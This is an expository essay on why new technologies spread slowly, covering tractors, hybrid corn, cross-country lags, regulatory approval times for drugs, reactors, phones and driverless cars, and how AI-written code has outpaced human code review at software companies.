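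Manuelli and Seshadri reply that this comparison leaves out changes in tractor quality and farm wages. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages, which matter because horses need more human labour than tractors, stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

An invented example shows why wages matter. Suppose a field takes ten hours to plough with horses and four with a tractor, and that the other costs are $3 for the horses and $6 for the tractor. At a wage of 40 cents an hour, the horses cost $7 and the tractor $7.60, so the farmer should keep the horses. At 80 cents an hour, the horses cost $11 and the tractor $9.20. A better tractor that did the same job for $5 plus wages would cost $6.60 at the 40-cent wage, which is less than the horses.

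Manuelli and Seshadri build this reasoning into a model of American farming from 1910 to 1960. A typical farmer chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land, taking prices, wages and the quality of tractors as given. Manuelli and Seshadri deliberately leave out the usual reasons for delay. Farmers can rent any input, so they never have to borrow to buy a tractor or own enough land to make full use of one. They also don't have to learn anything new or pay to switch from horses.

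With the actual prices, wages and interest rates of the period, the model produces a slow, S-shaped rise in the number of tractors that closely matches the real one. Its estimates for farm employment and land prices are also reasonable, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 with the real figures. It is less accurate for horses, whose numbers fall too quickly after 1940. If wages stay at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. If the quality of tractors stays at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. The price of horses hardly affects the results.

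The close fit is less impressive than it looks, partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to reproduce the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. They also adjusted productivity each year so that the model matched total output. The fit therefore tests how well the model follows the path between the two dates. For that path they used five-year averages of prices and wages, which they acknowledge stand in for adjustment costs that the model leaves out. The result also depends on tractors and horses being very close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5. When they set the model's elasticities to one, it predicted far too few tractors.

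Even so, Manuelli and Seshadri's work shows that a slow S-shaped adoption curve is not by itself a sign of reluctant farmers or bad institutions. They do not address why tractors improved so slowly. If manufacturers learned from the farmers who used their machines, slow buying could also have slowed the improvements.

Daniel Gross, who also co-wrote the AT&T history, found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors spread rapidly in the few kinds of work that suited them, but spread further only once a more general design appeared. About 96% of the tractors that the main manufacturers built between 1917 and 1928 had wheels a fixed distance apart, which made them awkward for work between rows of growing crops. A farmer who bought one might still need horses for the rest of the year. Later general-purpose tractors could replace the horses altogether.

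On this evidence, tractors spread slowly in the 1920s mainly because they were not yet good enough. In the early 1930s, very low wages removed much of the reason to buy even a better one. After 1940, rising wages and better machines both encouraged farmers to buy tractors. Credit and the organisation of plantations may still have held back particular farms, but a model of one typical farmer can't show this.

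### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn spread much faster than the tractor. Breeders produced it by crossing selected lines of corn, and it yielded about 15–20% more than the varieties that farmers had planted before. The economist Zvi Griliches used it to work out why a technology arrives earlier, or spreads faster, in some places than in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the figures for each state and farming district:

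P = K/(1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

In this formula, P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling at which that share levels off. The number b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. When b is 1, the share climbs from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and when b is 0.5 it takes eight. To explain why a place was slow, we can then ask separately when hybrids arrived, how quickly farmers took them up and at what share the spread stopped.

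Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. The South's delay seems to have been due more to a lack of suitable seed than to conservative farmers. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may fail where the growing season is longer or the insects are different, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. The year a district reached 10% closely matched the year hybrids first clearly beat the older varieties in local trials, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

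So southern farmers were waiting for seed that worked. It was late partly because seed companies went first to the districts where they could sell the most. Slow public institutions were another reason the seed was not ready in Georgia. The agricultural research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early and achieved more than the size of their states' corn crops would suggest. Those in the Southeast produced little of importance until the mid-1940s, and private seed companies met obstacles there.

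Once suitable corn seed was on sale, profit largely explained how fast farmers adopted it. A 15% improvement adds nine bushels on an acre that yields 60 but only three on an acre that yields 20. Farmers in high-yield districts switched faster, and so did those who grew more acres of corn.

Part of the delay was a kind of human review. Farmers doubted the new seed, and almost all of them first tried it on a small part of their corn land, which gave them one result a year. Griliches notes that when results are uncertain, people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. If weather makes yields vary equally in two places, a simple statistical comparison takes nine times as many trials to confirm a gain of three bushels in one as a gain of nine in the other. Better technology can therefore take less time to check, as well as bring a larger reward.

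The share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids also differed by region. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but their share had levelled off at about 30–60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Yields there were so low and variable that hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land, and persuading the remaining farmers to switch would not have helped them.

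Griliches's explanation has weaknesses. Farmers on poor corn land were usually poor themselves, so the data could not fully separate the effect of low profits from that of a lack of education or money. The S-shaped formula also assumes that use rises simply because time passes. In the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) recalls being unhappy with this and trying a different model, in which better yields and cheaper seed drove adoption, much as better tractors do in Manuelli and Seshadri's account. By then Griliches thought it "largely a semantic issue" whether economists described diffusion as learning or as a series of sensible choices by people who face costs and lack information.

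Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from these estimates that hybrid corn took between four and twelve years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Diesel locomotives took 25 years and steam locomotives 54. Feigenbaum and Gross say hybrid corn spread quickly partly because little else on the farm had to change, and they make the same point about vaccines and antibiotics. That supports the view that reorganisation slows technologies down, but seed was also cheaper than a locomotive, and a farmer could test it on a corner of one field.

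### Lags across countries

Other economists have estimated delays for many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

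Some of that fall may be due to the slowest cases still missing from the recent average. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have taken 50 years to arrive anywhere.

These lags do not come from records of the day on which a country first used something. Economists infer them from the shape of a curve. In a simplified version of the equation that Fink and colleagues describe, the logarithm of a country's use of a technology is

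y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term grows quickly when a technology is new to a country and slowly later on. Between the first and second year after arrival it adds 0.69 × β₃, but between the twentieth and twenty-first it adds only 0.05 × β₃. If use is still growing very fast compared with other countries, the technology probably arrived recently, and D is large. The number β₁ moves the whole curve up or down and captures how intensively the country uses the technology.

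D includes delays from every cause. It would be large in a country whose ministry took decades to issue a permit, but also in one where wages were too low to make a labour-saving machine profitable, or where nobody had yet bred seed for the local climate.

Once an invention exists, its general state of development is much the same for every country, so immaturity alone can't explain why one country gets it decades after another. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that levels of adoption differ about five times as much between countries as incomes do, and that much the same countries lead across technologies. This suggests that the differences come from lasting features of the countries rather than quirks of each invention. Institutions are an obvious candidate, but differences in wages, education and market size also tend to persist for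 decades and could explain the same pattern.

Diffusion depends on how intensively a country uses a technology, as well as on when it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries has narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they use technologies has widened. In their model, these two changes account for 80% of the growth in the income gap since 1820. They link lower intensity to barriers to adoption and to distortions that favour some industries over others. But they infer these obstacles from low use, so the model can't show which one mattered in a particular country.

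On average, developing economies use the technologies that Fink and colleagues studied 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, although the gap has begun to close for post-2000 technologies. The shorter lags between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country are weak evidence that organisations have become quicker to change, because a country can import a new machine within a few years of its invention and still make little use of it for decades.

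## How much delay do official approvals add, and can it be cut?

Farmers could plant hybrid corn as soon as dealers sold suitable seed, but a company with a new medicine, reactor or driverless taxi has to wait for official permission, even if the product works and customers want it. The company first gathers evidence, such as results from clinical trials or road tests, and prepares an application. Officials then review it and decide. Agencies usually publish timing figures only for the review, although they also influence the earlier steps by setting the evidence they will accept.

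### Where the years go in drug development

An American company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people. Phase I trials look mainly for a safe dose, phase II trials for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials for confirmation in a larger group. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average times for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020:

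| Step | Years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 | 22% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 34% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 31% |
| Regulatory process | 1.3 | 12% |

If the FDA had decided instantly, the 10.5 years would have shrunk to 9.2. Halving the length of the trials would have saved 4.6 years.

Drugs for rare diseases show a similar split. Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino (2024), in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, studied 73 of these drugs that the FDA approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023. The median time from the first trial to the application was 7.2 years, and the median review took 244 days. The 7.2 years include the time companies spent writing up their results, so we can't tell from these figures how much of that period was paperwork.

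Regulators partly determine how long trials take. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before a company has shown that a drug helps patients live longer. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) compared 340 drugs approved between 2015 and 2022. Those with accelerated approval spent a median of 4.9 years in development before the company applied for approval, against 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited programme. This 2.3-year gap is longer than a typical FDA review. Some of it reflects the kinds of drugs involved, since cancer drugs use these programmes more than most. The company also still has to confirm the benefit after the drug goes on sale, so part of the evidence comes later.

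### More reviewers and a deadline

The FDA's own decision used to take much longer. In the 1980s taxpayers funded its drug reviews, and applications piled up. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would act on most applications. The current targets are six months for priority drugs and ten for others. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the clock starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA can meet a target by approving the drug, rejecting it or asking for more data.

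The median review fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024). The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians.

*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, credits the Act with about two thirds of the fall in approval times, from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Most of the Act's effect came in the first five years, as one would expect from queueing theory for an office with a large backlog.

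Since then, reviews have tended to take about as long as the targets allow. In Demirci and colleagues' data, the groups of drugs with priority review had medians of 236 to 245 days, or about eight months, which matches the six-month target plus the 60-day check. Five drugs that received special help during development but no priority review took a median of 365 days, which also matches their target. A shorter target might therefore speed up reviews further, if the agency has the staff to meet it.

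In June 2025 the FDA began trying to review selected drugs in one to two months through its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. The legal standards stayed the same, but the agency would see parts of each application earlier and a panel of senior officials would discuss each case. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and that the agency had approved 12 of them by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than usual. Saving eight months cuts out most of a normal review but shortens a ten-and-a-half-year development by only about 6%.

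Critics also complained that the programme might favour companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's conference report, *DIA*. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. At the same time, the agency had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after layoffs and early retirements in 2025, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). With too few reviewers, faster reviews for favoured drugs may delay other applications.

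### Safety after faster reviews

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the physicians Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs approved close to a deadline. After the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA's decisions bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe "black-box" warning.

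Few drugs leave the market, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the underlying data in a letter to the journal. Difficult applications may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the comparison group included drugs that ran past their deadline, which were presumably difficult too.

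Unwritten deadlines seem to have a similar effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators around the world approve more drugs at the end of the month or year. Drugs approved in these rushes later cause more serious side effects. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval. Either could reduce the harm from hurried decisions without making the average review much longer.

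We still have to weigh a rise in side effects against the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner. The economists Philipson and Sun estimated that faster reviews were worth $18–31 billion to companies and patients together, while the loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. In a related paper with Ernst Berndt and Adrian Gottschalk, they estimated that earlier access saved 140,000–310,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

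The upper limit on harm is less certain than it sounds, because the calculation relied on drugs that companies later withdrew, leaving out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Even if the Act did far more good than harm, Carpenter and his co-authors could still be right about the last few weeks before each deadline, because the estimated benefit is an average for the whole Act.

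Priority review raises the same trade-off. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that priority drugs were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. Priority drugs also brought a median gain of 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, compared with 0.007 for drugs with a standard review. Patients might reasonably accept more uncertainty about a drug as useful as the typical priority drug. The case for accepting it is weaker for the many drugs that now qualify for a faster pathway without evidence that they improve on existing ones. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 74% of new drugs after 2012 had at least one special designation or faster pathway, up from 49% before the Act.

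### Covid-19 vaccines

The first Covid-19 vaccine to win American authorisation, from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, needed only eleven months:

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the published genome of the virus to the first trial in people | 11 January to 23 April | 103 |
| Early trials, until the start of the large trial | 23 April to 27 July | 95 |
| Large trial, until the application | 27 July to 20 November | 116 |
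| FDA decision | 20 November to 11 December | 21 |

Several steps ran in parallel. The companies began the large trial while they were still following volunteers from the early ones, and they built up production before they knew whether the vaccine worked. In July the American government ordered 100 million doses, which it would pay for only if the vaccine was authorised. It took on more risk with other manufacturers, paying for factories and doses in advance. The FDA reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file.

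The FDA decided in three weeks instead of many months, using emergency powers that require less evidence than full approval. It asked for a median of only two months' follow-up after the last dose, and didn't give full approval until August 2021, when it had data from a longer period.

Pfizer and BioNTech still ran a full-scale trial, randomly assigning about 44,000 people to the vaccine or a placebo. They then had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill with Covid-19. By the final analysis, 170 had, 162 of them in the placebo group. The wait was short because the virus was spreading fast. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease could take years to collect as many cases. The vaccine's designers also had a head start from earlier work on related coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines.

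Some risk did move to the period after authorisation. Doctors did not recognise one rare side effect, heart inflammation that mostly affected young men, until 2021, after millions had received the vaccine. A longer trial of the same size would probably have missed it too, because it would have included too few young men.

Authorisation also soon stopped being the main limit on vaccination. By the end of December about three million Americans had received a first dose, far short of the government's goal of 20 million. Earlier authorisation would have saved lives only as fast as factories could supply the vaccine and clinics could give it.

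### Mobile telephones

Regulators also delay technologies for reasons that have little to do with safety. Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories outlined the cellular telephone network in 1947. It divides a city into small areas, or cells, so that callers in cells far apart can use the same radio frequency. The electronics to pass a moving caller from cell to cell took two more decades to develop. At the end of 1971, AT&T gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the American airwaves, a detailed plan for a working network.

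The FCC then spent about ten years settling how much of the radio spectrum to set aside and whether AT&T should run the whole service. A trial in Chicago began in 1978, and the first American commercial network opened there in October 1983. Japan had opened one in 1979 and the Nordic countries in 1981. The technology was therefore ready at least four years before Americans could buy the service, and perhaps several years earlier.

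The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 how much such delays cost consumers. He used the way demand for a service responds to its price to estimate how much more than that price customers would have paid rather than go without. Added up across customers, this is what consumers lose each year the service doesn't exist. For mobile telephones in the mid-1990s, Hausman put the loss in the tens of billions of dollars a year, up to about $50 billion.

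Multiplying this figure by ten years of delay would exaggerate the loss. The first handheld mobile phone to go on sale, in 1983, cost $3,995 and weighed nearly a kilogram, and one from 1975 would have been worse. An earlier start might have encouraged manufacturers to improve phones sooner, but they would still have had to wait for better chips and batteries. Even a small fraction of Hausman's estimate would be a large loss from a decision about spectrum. But the FCC eventually licensed two competing networks in each city, which probably served customers better than the single AT&T network it might have approved in the early 1970s.

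Although hiring reviewers would not have settled that argument about who should own the airwaves, it might have helped with the next step, when hundreds applied for licences and the FCC held hearings to compare the rivals for each city. The agency replaced the hearings with lotteries, which attracted speculators who won licences and resold them. In 1994 it began to auction spectrum instead. Both methods were faster than hearings because officials no longer had to judge which applicant was best.

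### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor needs far more checking than a telephone network. Critics often blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the small number of new American reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It has met that deadline in several recent cases, including a 14-month review of a small reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build at Clinch River, Tennessee (NRC, 2026).

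In November 2026 the NRC also issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, the Long Mott project, on an 18-month review schedule. It was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), a copy of the agency's announcement. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that staff finished the safety evaluation a month early, which an NRC spokesperson attributed to a core team of technical experts and close work with the applicant.

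The deadline covers only part of the wait. NuScale, another reactor company, began talking to the NRC in 2008 but did not apply for approval of its first design until the end of 2016. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. A company with a construction permit also needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel or run the reactor.

A nuclear plant still has to be built after it is licensed. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, received their combined licences in February 2012, about four years after the application. The first entered service in July 2023. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided in 18 months, the first reactor might have opened about two and a half years earlier, nearly 13 years after the application instead of 15.

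Cost is often a harder obstacle than approval. The NRC had finished reviewing NuScale's first design when the company's customers in Utah and neighbouring states cancelled their project in 2023, after the expected price of the electricity had risen by more than half. August quotes Dow as saying that the Texas permit "does not represent a final decision" to build. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) describes costs as still high and some projects as troubled.

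The NRC may be partly to blame for those costs, because safety rules affect how much steel, concrete and documentation a reactor needs, and changes during construction can require new approvals. Faster decisions would leave these requirements in place. Looser requirements might make reactors cheaper, but they would change how safe reactors have to be as well as how long reviews take.

### Self-driving cars

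Self-driving cars allow an unusually clear comparison because some American states required permits and others had almost no such requirement. Modern development is often dated to 2004, when the Pentagon's research agency held a desert race that no vehicle finished. Google started the project now called Waymo in 2009, and in October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona. Arizona had no lengthy approval process for such services, so permits can explain very little of the 16 years between the race and the Phoenix launch.

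California was stricter. Waymo began giving its employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, and it received the last permit it needed to charge the public for them in August 2023. If the cars were already good enough in March 2022, permits delayed the service there by up to 17 months, about 7% of the time since 2004. The delay from permits may have been shorter, since the company was still testing and improving the cars.

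Proving that a car is safe can take much longer than a permit. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 how far cars would have to drive to prove it from road tests alone. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car drives n miles without a death and its true rate is r per mile, the chance of that record is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the car's rate is below the human one, we need this chance to be no more than 5% at the human rate, which gives

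n = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to complete the test. Using more cars would shorten it but expose more people to unproven vehicles. Developers can partly avoid this problem by using simulations and counting minor crashes, which are much more common than deaths, though neither method predicts deaths perfectly.

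Permits have mattered more for other designs and places. Federal safety rules were written for cars with steering wheels and pedals, so makers of vehicles without them needed exemptions, which could take years to get. Waymo avoided this problem by adapting ordinary cars. A state or city that requires a human driver can also keep the service out, however safe the cars become.

California's experience with Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, also shows how hard it is to judge safety in advance. Cruise and Waymo received their permits to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco on the same day. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Within weeks the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the accident.

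### Software for the government

Officials also have to approve much of the software they use themselves. An American federal agency must authorise the security of a cloud service, which is software that runs on the supplier's computers, before using it. The government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, in 2011 so that agencies could reuse one another's checks.

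A supplier typically had to describe how it met several hundred security requirements, pay an independent assessor to test whether it did, and find an agency willing to sponsor the application. The FedRAMP office then reviewed the file again. Small suppliers could get stuck before any official review began, because they needed an agency's sponsorship to get authorised and agencies wanted software that was already authorised.

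In March 2025 the office announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written description with automatic checks that can run continuously, and suppliers in its first trial did not need a sponsor. That summer the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, reported that the final review took about five weeks, down from more than a year, and that it had authorised more than twice as many services as in the whole previous year.

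Most of those services still used the older route, since 20x was only a pilot, so automatic checks can't account for most of the improvement. The office had also cleared its backlog and repeated less of the work that assessors and sponsors had already done. The five weeks don't include the months a supplier may spend on preparation and assessment, which 20x is meant to shorten. Waiting times also don't show whether the repeated checks used to catch serious faults. If they rarely did, the government has saved a year with almost no loss of security.

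### Staff, deadlines and parallel steps

Adding staff shortens delays when finished applications are waiting for someone to read them, as they were at the FDA in 1992. It helps much less when a trial still needs patients to fall ill or recover, or when officials disagree about what the rule should be, as they did over mobile phones.

A deadline can speed up an agency that has spare capacity or leaves applications sitting idle. An agency without enough reviewers can meet the same deadline only by neglecting other applications, asking fewer questions, rejecting more companies or demanding more work before it accepts an application and starts the clock. In the last case, the published review time falls but the company waits just as long. The effect of a deadline is therefore hard to judge without figures for staffing, rejections and the time companies spend before their applications are accepted.

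Running steps in parallel puts money at risk but doesn't reduce safety, provided that officials still wait for the evidence. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of approval and needs a $200 million factory that takes a year to build. If the company builds the factory before the decision, it has a 40% chance of wasting the money, an expected loss of $80 million. It also has a 60% chance of selling the drug a year earlier, so building early is worthwhile if that year is worth more than about $133 million. Few ordinary drugs would justify taking this risk at every step. A pandemic vaccine easily did, but much of its value went to the public rather than to the manufacturer, which is a good reason for governments to share the cost.

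Approving a product first and collecting some of the evidence later shifts risk to the people who use it. This is easier to defend when harm shows up quickly and officials can reverse the decision. California could take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of an accident. But a drug that slowly damages the heart may reach millions of patients before anyone notices, and an unsafe reactor is hard to dismantle once it has run.

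## What happens when AI writes code faster than people can review it?

Most software needs no official approval. Programming teams decide how carefully to check each change, and they can often undo a bad one within minutes. So when AI began to write code faster than people could check it, software companies could change how they reviewed code without waiting for a regulator.

Programmers usually propose a change in a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or delete and explains why. One or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines and may ask for revisions. Once they approve it, somebody merges the change into the shared program. This process, called code review, catches mistakes, teaches newcomers and spreads knowledge of the program beyond the person who wrote each part. Review bots, which comment on pull requests automatically, can do some of the checking.

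Until recently it wasn't clear that AI sped up experienced programmers. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Lijo later reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and found that the range of plausible effects just includes zero. Fixes after review took only about five minutes longer per task with AI, so review probably explains little of the slowdown.

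METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the developers left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

### An order to double output

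*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a customer-support software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told its several hundred engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

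The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after starting to use AI, output has grown by a factor of 1.8. If those coworkers go from 20 to 24, theirs has grown by a factor of 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.8 divided by 1.2, or a factor of 1.5.

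Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain built up with use. On a logarithmic scale, the researchers' preferred estimate of the total gain is

0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + L)

where L is the number of lines that AI had written for the developer by the end of the previous month. For someone with 50,000 such lines the sum is 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46. The researchers' main estimate for the company's AI users in April 2026 is also 1.46 times. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. That doesn't prove that heavier use would help everyone, since productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster.

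The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at about the same time, in early 2026. He and his colleagues can't tell whether it came from better AI models, review bots or something unrelated to AI, so they put AI's total effect at between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Averaged over all the months after a developer started, the preferred method gives a rise of 22%. Two methods that compare each new user only with people who had not yet started give 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. By 2026, so few developers still worked without AI that these comparisons rely on a small group.

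The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But some of the extra lines may be wordier code, and nobody measured the code's value. The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with generous budgets and many new projects. In code repositories (where a program's files are stored) created before 2022, the estimated gain in output from adopting AI was only about 12%, which could be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer ones.

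### Who checked the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from reviewers fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

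Because the total grew so much, the percentages hide how much reviewing people still did. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, and the shares above imply roughly these numbers:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

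Only about 26 of the 210 extra pull requests received a written comment from a person. The number of pull requests with such comments rose by two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. He and his colleagues also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for detailed review seems to have been nearly fixed, as in the queueing examples, and the company handled most of the extra pull requests without using more of that capacity.

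A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read every line and found nothing to add, or a bot may already have pointed out the small mistakes that people used to comment on. These approvals look the same in the records as approvals by people who barely looked.

### How long changes waited

The slowest code changes began to take longer in 2025. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved work on a change until it was merged. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten changes were merged, peaked near 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that a person commented on, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

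Overall waits fell because fewer changes went through detailed human review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some pull requests. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work skip careful human review, since reviewers did not get faster. That seems right, though the 73 hours are weaker evidence of a lasting backlog than they appear. If bots handle the easy changes, people review the hard ones, which take longer even without a backlog.

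AI-written changes also spent more time in review. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably didn't come from extra fixes. Reviewers may have had less time for them or found them harder to understand, but developers may also have used AI for more complicated changes.

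Human review therefore slowed delivery at this company in 2025, at least for the slowest changes, and the company then loosened the limit by introducing automatic approval. Output rose steeply in early 2026, as expected if review had been what limited it. But developers were also using AI much more and had access to two new models that many programmers considered large improvements, so the timing doesn't prove that review had been the bottleneck.

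Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported a similar strain elsewhere. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, in which AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests, 91% more review time and 154% larger changes, but only 21% more completed tasks. Faros has a reason to publicise bottlenecks because it sells tools for finding them, and its customers may not be typical, so these figures suggest only that the company He and colleagues studied was not unique.

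### What reviewers say

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company what reviewing feels like and what they look for, which records of clicks and comments don't show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy reviewing loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026.

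Reviewers' work had moved away from details. Among those who could compare with the time before AI, 71% said they now paid more attention to matters such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Bots can catch many small errors, which leaves people free to ask whether a change makes sense. But 56% also spent more effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem, and part of that work was new. Before AI, a programmer who wrote a strange piece of code could usually explain why. Now some authors had not read their own code closely and could only say that the AI had done it that way.

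The survey asked whether particular problems had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI:

| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
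| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

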